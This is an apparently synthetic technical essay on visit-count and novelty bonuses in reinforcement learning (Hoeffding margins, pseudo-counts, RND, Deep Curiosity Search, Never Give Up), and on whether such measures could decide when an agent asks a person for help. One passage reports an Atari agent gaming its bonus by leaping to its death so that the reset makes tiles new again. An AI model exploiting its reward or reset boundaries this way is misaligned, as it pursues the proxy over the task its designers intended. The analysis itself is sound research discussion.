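# Episodic and Lifelong Novelty Counts as Measures of What an Agent Does Not Know

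## Visit counts and what they say about ignorance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. At each moment the agent is in some state, such as a square on a map or the current screen of a video game. It takes an action, such as a step to the left, and receives a new state and a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Many tasks are divided into episodes, and training can take millions of them. An episode runs from the start until the agent succeeds, dies or runs out of time, and then the task resets.

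An agent that only repeats what has worked so far will miss better options elsewhere, and it may run into unfamiliar kinds of trouble. Both problems come from gaps in its knowledge, and a simple way to look for those gaps is to count how often the agent has visited each state. Exploration research turns a low count into an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, write the agent's total reward as r + αb, where r is the task reward, b is the bonus and α is the bonus's weight. A low count could instead be used to make the agent more cautious, so that it slows down or asks a person what to do. For either purpose, the count can cover the current episode or all of training, and the same state can be new by one count and familiar by the other.

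### From a count to a margin of error

Suppose an agent tries one action in one state n times and averages the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. How far can that average be from the true mean?

*An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. If p is the true mean and p̂ is the average of n independent samples, each between 0 and 1, then for any margin t, the chance that p̂ exceeds p by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).

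In the proof, s is any positive number. If p̂ exceeds p by at least t, then the n deviations from p sum to at least nt, and e raised to s times that sum is at least e^(snt). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected value of the exponential divided by e^(snt). Because the samples are independent, that expected value is a product of n factors, one per sample, and each factor is at most e^(s²/8) because each sample lies between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snt), which is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²).

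The same cap applies to an average that falls short of p. Adding the two gives a chance of at most 2e^(−2nt²) that the average misses by t or more in either direction. Now set this equal to d, the chance of error one is willing to accept, and solve for t:

t = √( ln(2/d) / (2n) )

With d = 0.05, the margin is 1.36 at n = 1, 0.136 at n = 100 and 0.0136 at n = 10,000. A hundred times as many visits make the estimate ten times as precise. The margin at n = 1 gives no information, because the reward had to lie between 0 and 1 anyway. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which applies the same formula to the chance that a sampled run meets its goal, clips the interval to that range. The interval is shorter than the range only from the eighth sample on.

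Strehl and Littman's algorithm adds a bonus of β/√n to the estimated value of each action, where β is a constant, and always takes the action with the highest total. They proved that with high probability such an agent acts near-optimally on all but a limited number of steps. The square root matters because a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/n cannot give this kind of guarantee, since the agent stops exploring too soon. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite Kolter and Ng's earlier proof of this.

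### What the formula takes for granted

Hoeffding's inequality is about samples, and a counter records visits. Several things have to be true before one can stand in for the other.

All n samples must come from the same distribution, or p̂ estimates a blend of past conditions. Strehl and Littman also need the samples to be independent, which is not guaranteed because what the agent saw on early visits affects whether it returns. They treat this problem separately and show that their bounds still hold.

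A visit count measures ignorance only if each visit also yields a sample of what the agent is trying to learn. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that cannot always see their reward, for instance because the human who gives it has left. The reward still exists, but the agent learns nothing about it from the visit. Their algorithm therefore counts only the visits on which the agent observed the reward. If a reward can never be observed, however, its count stays at zero, its bonus stays at the maximum, and the agent keeps trying forever. To prevent this, the algorithm assumes the worst about any reward the agent has never seen, while a second exploration routine makes sure the agent first tries hard enough to see whatever can be seen. In the paper's example, one path leads to gold, one to a snake and one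 to an outcome that is always hidden. The agent ends up taking the gold, even if the hidden outcome is a bigger treasure.

Finally, the learner has to keep what it sampled. Strehl and Littman's algorithm uses only the first m experiences of each state-action pair and stops the counter at m too, so the count always equals the number of samples behind the estimate. With a neural network, later training can overwrite what the network learned from early visits without lowering the count.

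### Lifelong and episodic counts

The lifelong count N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s in all of training. The episodic count Ne(s) is the number of times it has been there in the current episode. Papers also call the first global, across-training or inter-episodic, and the second intra-life. Ne returns to zero for all states at every reset and N does not, so Ne can never be larger than N. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes the same distinction between global bonuses, which score a state against lifelong experience, and episodic bonuses, which start afresh each episode. In their simplest experiments, Henaff and colleagues use a lifelong bonus of 1/√N and an episodic bonus that is 1 on the first visit to a state in the episode and 0 afterwards.

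A reset clears the episodic count, Ne, but leaves the agent's policy and learned estimates unchanged. After a reset, Ne therefore understates what the agent knows from earlier episodes. It is a better measure when little carries over between episodes, as in a contextual MDP, a family of tasks in which each episode draws a new context, such as a new map.

### Counting images

Neither count works on raw images. Two frames of a video game are seldom identical, so nearly every state has a count of zero. Bellemare and colleagues got around this with the pseudo-count, an estimated count for states that never repeat exactly. They train a model that assigns a probability to each image. Let ρ be the probability of an image x now, and ρ′ its probability after the model has seen x once more. If the model were doing ordinary counting, ρ would equal N̂/n̂ for some count N̂ out of a total n̂, and ρ′ would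 equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving the two equations gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If seeing an image once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.1 to 11/101, about 0.109, the pseudo-count is 10. A very small rise means a large pseudo-count, and a big rise means the image was new. Because the model treats similar images alike, an image can have a positive pseudo-count without ever having appeared.

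The ordering of the pseudo-counts is more trustworthy than their scale. Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top of the screen 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts put the two positions in the right order and grew roughly in line with the real counts. But they were only a fraction of the real counts, and the ratio between them was different, so putting them into the margin formula would give the wrong margin.

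Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023), in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found a neater way to estimate visit counts. At each visit they flip a set of fair coins with outcomes +1 and −1 and train a network to predict the flips from the image. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction for an image seen n times is the average of those n sets of flips. The square of an average of n such flips is 1/n in expectation, so the mean square of the network's outputs estimates the inverse count.

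Random network distillation (RND) does not use counts. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) train one neural network to copy the output of another, whose random weights are frozen, on the states the agent visits. The copying error is the bonus. To check that the error falls as familiarity grows, they trained the copier on handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit the copier trained on, the lower its error on new ones.

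Burda and colleagues name four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in the thing predicted, a model too limited for the task, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first is epistemic uncertainty, which more relevant data would reduce. RND trains a network to copy a fixed one, which removes the randomness and can remove the model's limits, but training can still be imperfect. Lobel and colleagues object that nobody knows how fast the RND bonus falls as visits increase. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, that for infinitely wide networks RND's expected squared error equals the variance among the predictions of a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starts. Their formula for that variance includes the training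 inputs but not the target outputs, so RND, like a count, measures only exposure to inputs.

Burda and colleagues never reset the copier between episodes, so their measure is lifelong. Episodic measures for images usually store an embedding of each observation (the vector a neural network assigns to it) and check how close each new embedding is to those already stored.

### Four places in one building

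Suppose an agent has trained for 10,000 episodes in the same building and is partway through another. It crossed a hall and a corridor once each in every past episode. In the current episode, it has passed through the hall fifty times and has not yet entered the corridor. It has also found a room it had never seen before and entered it fifty times. The building has a cupboard that the agent has never opened. The bonuses below are what the agent would earn on its next entry to each place, with that entry included in the count.

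| Place | N | Ne | Margin from N (d = 0.05) | Lifelong bonus 1/√N | First-visit episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 10,050 | 50 | 0.0135 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Corridor | 10,000 | 0 | 0.0136 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Room | 50 | 50 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Cupboard | 0 | 0 | none | 1 | 1 |

The episodic count does not distinguish the corridor from the cupboard. If the building never changes, this is badly wrong, because the agent has ten thousand samples from the corridor and none from the cupboard. An agent that asked for help whenever Ne was zero would have asked at the entrance to the corridor in every episode. The episodic count also does not distinguish the room from the hall, although the agent's margin of error is fourteen times as wide in the room.

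Suppose now that the floors are wet on some days, that each floor stays wet or dry for the whole episode, and that the agent notices which on entering. From its 10,000 crossings, the agent knows how often the corridor is wet to within about 0.014. It does not know whether the corridor is wet today, and an episodic count of zero correctly signals this. In the room, the agent knows whether the floor is wet today, but all fifty of its entries were on the same day. They therefore count as only one sample of how often the room is wet, and the margin of 1.36 is so wide that they provide no evidence of that frequency.

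So the right n depends on the question. For anything that never changes it is N. For today's value of something that holds for a whole episode, all that matters is whether Ne is above zero. And for how often such a thing happens it is the number of separate episodes in which the agent visited, which neither count records. (For the corridor N happens to match it, because the agent crossed once per episode.)

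### A bonus is not a trigger

Novelty is something to seek in exploration but a warning in deference, which means handing a decision to a mentor, teacher or human, or asking them what to do. An agent's trigger is the measured quantity and threshold that make it ask, stop or act cautiously. There are several reasons to hesitate before using an exploration bonus as a trigger, even one that works well for exploration.

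Errors in a novelty measure matter more when it is used to trigger a request for help than when it is used as an exploration bonus. If a bonus is too high somewhere, the agent goes there and wastes some steps, but the count rises and the bonus fades. If the measure is too low to trigger a request for help, the agent continues alone in a place it does not understand, and the count will not reveal the mistake. Burda and colleagues plotted their bonus over one episode of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game full of traps, and many of its peaks came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. That is fine in a game, where the agent can restart after dying, but a person supervising a robot would want it to stop well before such a peak.

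The scale of a bonus can change during training, because a bonus only has to be larger in newer places. Burda and colleagues divide theirs by a running estimate of how much the bonus returns vary, to keep its size manageable. A threshold needs a fixed scale, so that a given number means the same amount of ignorance in the first week as in the last.

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021) proposes subtracting the novelty bonus instead of adding it, to keep the agent away from actions whose consequences the recordings do not show. The bonus has to be subtracted from the estimated value of the actions the agent is considering next. Subtracting it from the recorded rewards would achieve nothing, because recorded actions are familiar by definition.

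Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues tried this with RND in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023). RND distinguished recorded actions from unfamiliar ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks did, but agents trained with the penalty scored below existing methods. They did so because the part of the agent that picks actions could not reach actions with a low penalty through small adjustments. Performance recovered once the researchers changed how the frozen network combines state and action. A training penalty is different from a decision to call for help, but the case shows that a measure can recognise novelty and still be of little use for steering an agent away from it.

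A high visit count also does not imply competence, meaning how likely the agent is to succeed from a state. Suppose an agent with a settled policy has tried fifty times to open a safe and failed every time. The margin at n = 50 is 0.19, so the high count lets the agent conclude that its chance of success is very probably below one in five. It has an excellent reason to ask for help, but a trigger based on novelty would never fire because the state is already familiar.

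### Paying for variation that teaches nothing

A count can steer an agent away from knowledge even when it is used as a bonus. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this for a small imaginary machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes an irreversible choice between two modes. In "Inspect", it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the machine's display then stays off. In "Play", the display keeps running, with digits and colours that respond to button presses by a partly random rule. The agent already knows this rule, which doesn't depend on whether or when the alarm will ring. The agent would notice the alarm ringing in either mode.

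There are four possible observations, and the bonus for each is one over the square root of its pseudo-count, which here is the number of times it has occurred plus one. An agent that inspects sees almost nothing but the blank observation from then on, so its bonus shrinks. An agent that plays spreads its steps over several observations, and the bonus for each shrinks more slowly. Over H steps, the inspecting agent receives a total bonus of at most 2√H + 2, while an agent that always presses one particular play button receives at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. These bounds are 18 and 18.3 at 64 steps, and 202 and 279 at 10,000 steps. For every horizon of 64 steps or more, each policy that maximises the expected bonus skips the inspection.

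No finite amount of waiting can recover the information such an agent gives up. After any stretch of silence, an alarm that will ring later and one that will never ring have produced the same record, so any method of guessing from it must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. The count went up with every flicker of the display, but watching the flickers did not reduce the agent's ignorance. A reward for information gain, which measures how far the agent's beliefs about the alarm have moved, favours inspection at every finite horizon.

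The proof applies to an agent that maximises the bonus perfectly, not to how a learning algorithm would behave before reaching that point. It also depends on a finite horizon. Over an endless run, every policy collects an infinite total bonus and an average of zero per step, so the bonus no longer favours either choice. But the failure is the same with either count, because the machine runs once without a reset, which makes N and Ne equal. After 10,000 steps, the observations the agent keeps seeing have counts in the thousands, so a trigger set to fire on a low count would not fire. If the alarm has not rung by then, the agent may well be nearly sure that it never will, because the starting beliefs that Viteri and colleagues give it make long delays very unlikely. It can't be certain, though, because an alarm due at a later step would have left the same record, so neither count can distinguish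 an alarm that is still to come from one that will never ring.

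## Deep Curiosity Search: visit records wiped at each new game

Unlike the alarm machine, a video game restarts thousands of times during training, so the gap between the lifelong and episodic counts grows. *Deep Curiosity Search* (Stanton and Clune, 2018) named the contrast between across-training (lifelong) and intra-life (episodic) novelty for deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network chooses the actions. Most exploration bonuses of the time rewarded across-training novelty. Stanton and Clune rewarded only intra-life novelty, and gave two reasons why a record wiped at each new game might guide an agent better than one that is never wiped.

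### The curiosity grid

The method divides each room of an Atari 2600 game into equal square tiles, usually 16 pixels on a side, and reads the character's position from the game's memory. The agent earns 1 for touching a tile for the first time and 0 for touching it again. When the character has lost all its lives and a new game begins, the program clears the record of touched tiles. This is the first-visit episodic bonus from the building example, with tiles in place of states.

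The agent's total reward is βR + (1 − β)I, where R is the game reward, clipped between −1 and 1, and I is the reward for a new tile. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, Stanton and Clune set β to 0.25. A new tile is then worth 0.75 and picking up a key only 0.25, so the agent has a strong incentive to explore. The network also receives the grid as an extra image, which shows where the character has been in the current game.

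### The hallway and the key

The first argument concerns states that the agent visits too early. Suppose a locked door stands at the end of a hallway and the key is elsewhere. An agent that repeatedly visits the hallway early in training uses up the lifelong bonus there. When it later finds the key, it has little incentive to go back and may never learn to open the door.

Suppose the hallway has 20 tiles and the agent has crossed it once in each of 2,499 games. Under a lifelong bonus of 1/√N, the next crossing earns 0.02 per tile, or 0.4 in total. Under the curiosity grid, the same crossing earns 20, as it did in the first game.

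The lifelong count is accurate for the hallway, which the agent knows well. But the agent has never been at the door with a key, so it doesn't know what happens there. A count that treated "hallway with key" as a separate state would be zero. The argument therefore depends on the count treating the hallway with and without the key as the same state, as Stanton and Clune acknowledge. They expect neural networks to do this, and they note that it is difficult to design a state description that avoids it.

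People who know the game can, however, include such details in the description of a place. One version of the exploration algorithm in *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) treats the same spot as a different place depending on which keys the character holds. With that description, the hallway counts as new in a lasting record once the agent has the key.

The curiosity grid records only room and position, so within a single game it has the same limitation. An agent that walks the hallway first and then picks up the key earns nothing for walking back. Resetting the grid helps in later games, where fetching the key before walking the hallway earns the same bonus as doing it the other way round. Training can therefore switch between the two orders until the agent happens to open the door and collects the game's own reward. The reset stops visits in earlier games from reducing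 the hallway's bonus, but it doesn't identify the hallway as worth revisiting.

### The swimmer who learned to climb

The second argument is that a lifelong bonus can leave an agent without skills it once learned. In a cross-shaped maze, the agent must swim to explore the west branch, climb mountains to explore the east, and master other skills for the remaining two. It explores the west until the bonus there runs low, then goes east. While the network learns to climb, it may lose the ability to swim, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The visit count for the west branch stays high, so nothing draws the agent back. It ends up specialized in whatever it learned last, even though its visit counts cover the whole maze.

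The maze comes from an earlier paper, *Curiosity Search*, in which Stanton and Clune (2016) evolved simulated robots in mazes with coloured doors, where each colour took a separate skill to open. Under an existing method that rewards a robot for ending up somewhere other robots have not, the population covered every branch but a typical robot explored only one. Robots rewarded for the tiles they touched and the doors they opened in their own lifetimes explored much more of the maze. The robots did not learn during their lives, so the specialists could not have arisen through forgetting. The experiment is evidence that rewarding exploration within a lifetime produces generalists, but it does not show that forgetting makes a lifelong count fail.

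*On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* (Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence. They trained an agent with a count-based bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* until it stalled at 6,600 points. They then trained a separate copy that began every episode where the first agent had stalled, and it scored as high as 14,500. Neither longer training nor a larger network got the original agent past 6,600. Its stored experience already included states beyond that point, but it could not learn from them without damaging the behaviour it needed to reach them.

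Fedus and colleagues also divided the game into segments by score and trained the network on one segment at a time. Training on any one of the first five segments raised the prediction error in the other four. In *Pong*, training on one segment generally lowered the error in the others.

A lifelong count can therefore overstate what a network still knows. The size of the overstatement depends on the game and cannot be determined from the count.

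### A reset does not detect forgetting

Clearing the record makes the west branch rewarding again, but the reward would be just as large if the agent still swam perfectly. The episodic component of *Never Give Up* (2020), a successor that combined episodic and lifelong novelty, has the same property. It can reward a state the agent has visited thousands of times as much as one it has never seen. A reset therefore encourages the agent to practise everything in every game, whether or not it needs the practice.

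So neither count would be a good trigger for calling for help when an agent can no longer swim. At the water's edge, an agent with a lifelong count in the thousands would not call, while one using an episodic count would call in every game, as at the corridor in the building example. Finding out whether an agent has lost a skill requires measuring its current performance or prediction error, as Fedus and colleagues did.

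Stanton and Clune considered letting lifelong counts decay gradually instead. They objected that it is hard to choose which states should become rewarding again and when, and that the choice depends on the task. Clearing the whole grid avoids that choice.

Ecoffet and colleagues, including Clune, later proposed a different remedy for a closely related problem, which they call detachment. For example, an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, then drifts into the eastern one and exhausts the bonus there. The unexplored half of the western maze would still offer a bonus, but the path to it no longer does, and the network has probably forgotten the way. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) likewise attributes detachment to a distant bonus combined with forgetting. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that slowly restoring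 exhausted bonuses could make the same failure repeat indefinitely. Their algorithm instead keeps a permanent archive of the places it has reached and how to get back to them. It averaged 43,763 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* without game-specific knowledge, although it relied on a deterministic simulator during training.

### Scores with and without the reset

Stanton and Clune added the grid to A2C, a standard learning algorithm, and tested it with 25 runs of 640 million frames each for their two main games. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the median score was 3,500. The lifelong pseudo-counts of Bellemare and colleagues had reached 3,439 after 400 million frames, and a later version reached 3,705. A2C alone failed to find the first key in all but a handful of episodes. On *Seaquest*, a submarine game with frequent rewards, the grid raised the median from 1,791 to 3,443.

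The near-tie on *Montezuma's Revenge* is not a clean comparison of the two counts, because the curiosity grid used exact positions from the game's memory, while pseudo-counts are computed from images. The agent could also see the grid. When Stanton and Clune hid the grid from the agent but kept the bonus, scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* fell, although at least a quarter of the runs still matched the full method. On *Seaquest*, hiding the grid made almost no difference.

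How much a bonus helps can depend heavily on what the agent can remember within an episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* includes tests on a game with an invisible path. A wrong step sends the agent back to the start but leaves the path unchanged, so it has to remember where it has stepped. The researchers gave several networks the same bonus, which in such grid worlds approximates an episodic count of positions. With the bonus, success rose from 0.17 to 0.63 for the network that gained most and from 0.14 to 0.17 for an LSTM, an older kind of memory network. It fell from 0.06 to zero for a network without memory.

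The most direct tests of the reset are two variants in the supplement to *Deep Curiosity Search*. In one, the program never cleared the grid, which made it a lifelong record, and the agent earned no reward on *Montezuma's Revenge*. This result is limited evidence for resetting because the variant is a very weak form of lifelong bonus. Each tile gives a reward of 1 once in all of training, whereas a bonus of 1/√N adds up to 18.6 over the first hundred visits. Stanton and Clune believe that the reward vanished too quickly for the network to learn from it. An agent using pseudo-count bonuses, which fade gradually, scored 3,439, so the failure is stronger evidence against one-time rewards than against lifelong counts.

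In the other variant, the program cleared the grid each time the character lost a life. This agent also scored nothing. Videos suggest that it learned to leap to its death, because the leap touched new tiles and dying made them count as new again. An episodic bonus therefore depends on where the designer sets the episode boundary, and an agent that can trigger the reset may learn to exploit it.

The *Seaquest* result is harder to explain. The game takes place on a single screen, and the grid is nearly full after about 700 frames. Later in training, the agent had seen the whole screen many times, so the bonus can't have helped by leading it to unfamiliar places. Stanton and Clune suggest that practice in reaching every part of the screen made the agent better at dodging and at surfacing for air, but they did not test this.

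Results on ten other games, with ten runs each, were mixed. The grid beat both versions of pseudo-counts on *Amidar*, *Freeway*, *Gravitar* and *Tutankham*, in some cases narrowly. The later version of pseudo-counts scored 1,356 on *Venture* against 12 for the grid, and 15,806 on *Private Eye* against 1,105. The grid also rewards the agent for reaching every dead end, and Ecoffet and colleagues point to an agent that kept jumping just to touch new tiles. Stanton and Clune conclude that intra-life novelty is "not necessarily superior" and expect a combination to work best. In their 2016 maze experiments, robots evolved under both kinds of novelty together explored almost 90% of the cross-shaped maze, roughly 15 to 25% more than robots evolved under either alone.

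None of these scores tests the two arguments directly. That would require checking whether agents return to a hallway after finding a key, or whether they keep old skills while learning new ones.

### An episodic bonus across a sequence of tasks

An experiment in continual learning, where an agent learns one task after another, comes closer to testing retention. In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) trained agents on five grid-world tasks, then on the same five again. The tasks ranged from walking to an object to finding a hidden key in a maze. They ran ten training methods with and without a bonus proportional to 1/√Ne, clearing the counts at every reset and using the bonus only during training. Each figure below is an average over 20 runs. The last two columns give the share of its success rate that the agent had lost by the end of the sequence, counting only tasks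 it had learned to a set standard.

| Method | What carries over between tasks | Success, no bonus | Success, bonus | Loss, no bonus | Loss, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | Nothing | 0.374 | 0.302 | 75% | 91% |
| Scratch-Reuse | One saved policy per task | 0.525 | 0.357 | None | 2% |
| EWC | One network, with a penalty for changing weights that mattered earlier | 0.487 | 0.233 | 2% | 35% |
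| TeLAPA (the paper's own method) | An archive of varied policies for each task | 0.706 | 0.681 | 63% | 68% |
| Finetune | One network | 0.588 | 0.650 | 70% | 58% |
| Shrink-and-Perturb | One network, with smaller weights and added noise at each new task | 0.586 | 0.724 | 41% | 53% |
| Deep Fourier Features | One network with a different activation function | 0.388 | 0.710 | 21% | 41% |

The bonus raised average success for six of the ten methods and lowered it for four. Some changes, including TeLAPA's small drop, are well within the margin of error, but the fall for EWC and the rise for Deep Fourier Features are not. Lillo and Cheney conclude that the bonus is "not uniformly helpful". In their view, extra exploration can fill an agent's repertoire with behaviours of little use in later tasks. The share of tasks that TeLAPA learned to the required standard when first trained on them fell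 from 0.50 to 0.32.

The bonus also did not reliably protect old skills. The loss grew for six of the seven methods in the table, although the comparison is rough because the bonus changed which tasks the agents learned. With Deep Fourier Features, for example, agents learned 9% of tasks to the standard without the bonus and 46% with it.

The reset may have given so little protection here because an agent training on a locked-door task cannot return to the previous task, so no bonus in the current episode can lead it to practise there. In the cross-shaped maze, by contrast, all four branches are open in every game, so a fresh bonus can draw the agent back to the water.

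Forgetting is only part of the explanation, because the bonus also made Scratch worse at learning the task at hand. Scratch starts every task with a new network, yet the share of tasks it learned to the standard on first training fell from 0.33 to 0.24 with the bonus.

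## Never Give Up and Agent57: a memory emptied every episode

Stanton and Clune expected combining intra-life and across-training novelty to work better than using either alone. *Never Give Up* describes an agent that combines the two, built by researchers at DeepMind, which sees only the screen. It was the first agent to score above zero on *Pitfall!*, a jungle game with very rare rewards, without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features.

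Never Give Up computes the agent's bonus by multiplying an episodic factor by a lifelong one. The episodic factor comes from a memory that the program empties at every reset. The lifelong factor comes from random network distillation (RND), in which one network learns to copy another, fixed network, and its copying error falls over the whole of training. Two later agents, Agent57 and MEME, kept this bonus almost unchanged and improved how the agent learns from it.

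### From the screen to a pseudo-count

An agent needs a way to tell which differences between two screens matter. On a busy street, pedestrians and cars make every view new, so an agent could earn a large novelty bonus by standing still. *Never Give Up* avoids this by learning its embedding from the agent's own actions. One network turns each screen into a vector. A second, small network takes the vectors of two consecutive screens and predicts which action the agent took between them. The two networks are trained together on this prediction. Because the character's position helps predict the action and a passing car does not, training favours vectors that record what the agent can influence and leave out the rest.

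The memory is empty when an episode starts. At each step, the program compares the current embedding with those in the memory, computes the bonus, and then stores the current embedding. In *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), the memory holds up to 30,000 embeddings. Episodes last at most 30 minutes, which is 27,000 steps at four frames per step, so the memory can hold a whole episode.

The comparison has five steps:

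1. Find the k stored embeddings nearest to the current one, with k = 10, and take the squared distance to each.
2. Divide each squared distance by a running average of such distances. A result of 1 then stands for a typical distance in this game.
3. Subtract 0.008 from each result, and replace anything below zero with zero. Two screens whose embeddings lie within about 9% of the typical distance therefore count as identical.
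4. Convert each result x into a similarity K = ε/(x + ε), where ε is a small constant. This function is the inverse kernel. Identical screens have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the distance grows.
5. Add up the similarities. The sum is the pseudo-count, and the episodic bonus is roughly one over its square root:

episodic bonus = 1 / ( √(K₁ + K₂ + … + K₁₀) + 0.001 )

The constant 0.001 prevents division by zero. If K were 1 for identical screens and 0 for all others, and k had no limit, the sum would be an ordinary episodic count.

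The kernel comes close to this all-or-nothing behaviour. The main text of *Never Give Up* sets ε to 0.001, but its appendix and the Agent57 paper give 0.0001. A stored screen at 10% of the typical distance adds 0.048 to the pseudo-count with the smaller value and 0.33 with the larger. At 20% of the typical distance, it adds 0.003 and 0.03. Whether two similar views of a room count as one place or two can therefore depend on ε, which is unrelated to how much the agent knows about the room.

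### The bonus worked out by hand

The table applies the formula with ε = 0.0001. The last column multiplies the episodic bonus by 5, the lifelong factor's maximum value.

| What the memory holds, compared with the current screen | Pseudo-count | Episodic bonus | Bonus with the largest lifelong factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| One screen at the typical distance | 0.0001 | 90.6 | 453 |
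| Ten nearest screens, all at ten times the typical distance | 0.00001 | 240 | 1,201 |
| Ten nearest screens, all at the typical distance | 0.001 | 30.5 | 153 |
| One near-duplicate and nine screens at the typical distance | 1.001 | 1.00 | 4.99 |
| Ten near-duplicates | 10 | 0.316 | 1.58 |
| A thousand near-duplicates | 10 | 0.316 | 1.58 |

The value for an empty memory is 1 divided by 0.001, so it reflects the choice of constant. According to the documentation of DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement-learning library, the size of the episodic bonus changes drastically between environments and stages of training. DI-engine rescales each batch of bonuses so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. This keeps learning stable, but the number no longer has a fixed meaning, because the most novel screen in a batch scores 1 even if the agent knows every screen in the batch well.

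The last two rows are equal because the pseudo-count adds up only k = 10 similarities, each at most 1, so it cannot exceed 10. The tenth near-duplicate is the last one that lowers the bonus. With a pseudo-count of 10 and a 5% chance of error, the margin-of-error formula would give 0.43. An agent that relied on this count would never compute a smaller margin, however long it stayed.

The published algorithm sets the episodic bonus to zero when the square root of the pseudo-count, plus the constant, exceeds 8, apparently to remove the bonus in very familiar places. That would take a pseudo-count of about 64. With k = 10 the square root never exceeds 3.16, so the rule has no effect and the bonus never falls below 0.316.

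The cap does little to hinder exploration. The agent still gets almost a hundred times as much reward for a screen at the typical distance from everything in memory as for one it has seen ten times in the episode, which is more than enough to make it move on.

### A lifelong factor that only raises the bonus

The lifelong factor starts from the RND error on the current screen. The program keeps a running mean and standard deviation of this error and computes

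α = 1 + (error − mean) / standard deviation

It then limits α to the range 1 to 5 and multiplies the episodic bonus by the result. A screen with an average or lower error gets a factor of 1. An error one standard deviation above the mean gives a factor of 2, and an error four or more above gives 5. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, print the formula without the added 1, so their factor exceeds 1 only when the error is more than one standard deviation above the mean.

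The factor is never below 1, so visits in earlier episodes cannot push the bonus below its episodic value, which returns in full after every reset. The total never falls below 0.316, and none of its values indicates that the agent knows a place.

The factor also lacks a fixed scale. As the whole game becomes familiar, the error on each screen falls, and so do the mean and the standard deviation. If all three became a thousand times smaller, α would not change. A factor of 2 therefore means that a screen is less familiar than average for that stage of training. The gap in knowledge could be small or very large.

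Suppose that the places in the building example lie at typical distances from one another. The corridor, familiar from earlier episodes but not yet entered in this one, earns 30.5, while the unopened cupboard earns up to 153. The lifelong factor can therefore make the bonus differ between two places with the same episodic count. But the newly found room, after fifty entries in this episode, earns between 0.316 and 1.58. The corridor's bonus is at least 19 times as large, although the agent knows the corridor far better. Within an episode, a few visits lower the bonus far more than the lifelong factor can raise it.

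### Asking for help on a familiar route

Suppose a robot uses this bonus to decide when to call a person. It has followed the same route of 100 places thousands of times, passing each place once per episode. Each place lies at the typical distance from its nearest neighbours in memory. The lifelong factor stays at 1, its minimum, throughout.

Every place earns a bonus of at least 30.5 on the robot's first visit in an episode, and slightly less than 1 after that. If the robot calls whenever the bonus is above 1, it calls 100 times per episode, or 100,000 times in 1,000 episodes. A robot that called only at places with a lifelong count of zero would not call at all. More practice would not reduce the first robot's calls, because its memory is emptied at each reset and the lifelong factor cannot go below 1.

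A higher threshold removes most of these calls. At a threshold of 100, the only call comes at the first step of each episode, when the memory is empty and the formula gives 1,000. That is still 1,000 calls in 1,000 episodes, though a designer could remove these too by exempting the first step.

However, the higher threshold would miss other things. A place at the typical distance from its neighbours would trigger a call only if its lifelong factor were above 3.27, which requires an RND error more than two standard deviations above the mean. Once the robot had been in a place during the current episode, the bonus there could not exceed 5, so a robot that entered an unknown room, did not call on the first step and stayed there would not call later, even if it had never been in the room before that day.

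Calling once per place in every episode would make sense if something important changed there overnight and a person could tell the robot about it. Even then, the embedding could miss the change. It learns to keep what helps identify the robot's actions, so nothing in its training makes it record a new warning sign on a wall. Leaving out such details helps avoid distraction, but a cautious robot should notice a warning sign.

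### A maze with flickering walls

*Never Give Up* tests the embedding in the Random Disco Maze, a 21-by-21 grid in which the agent moves one square at a time. Each episode has a new maze and ends if the agent touches a wall. At every step, each piece of wall takes one of five colours at random, so the agent almost never sees the same picture twice. The bonus is the only reward.

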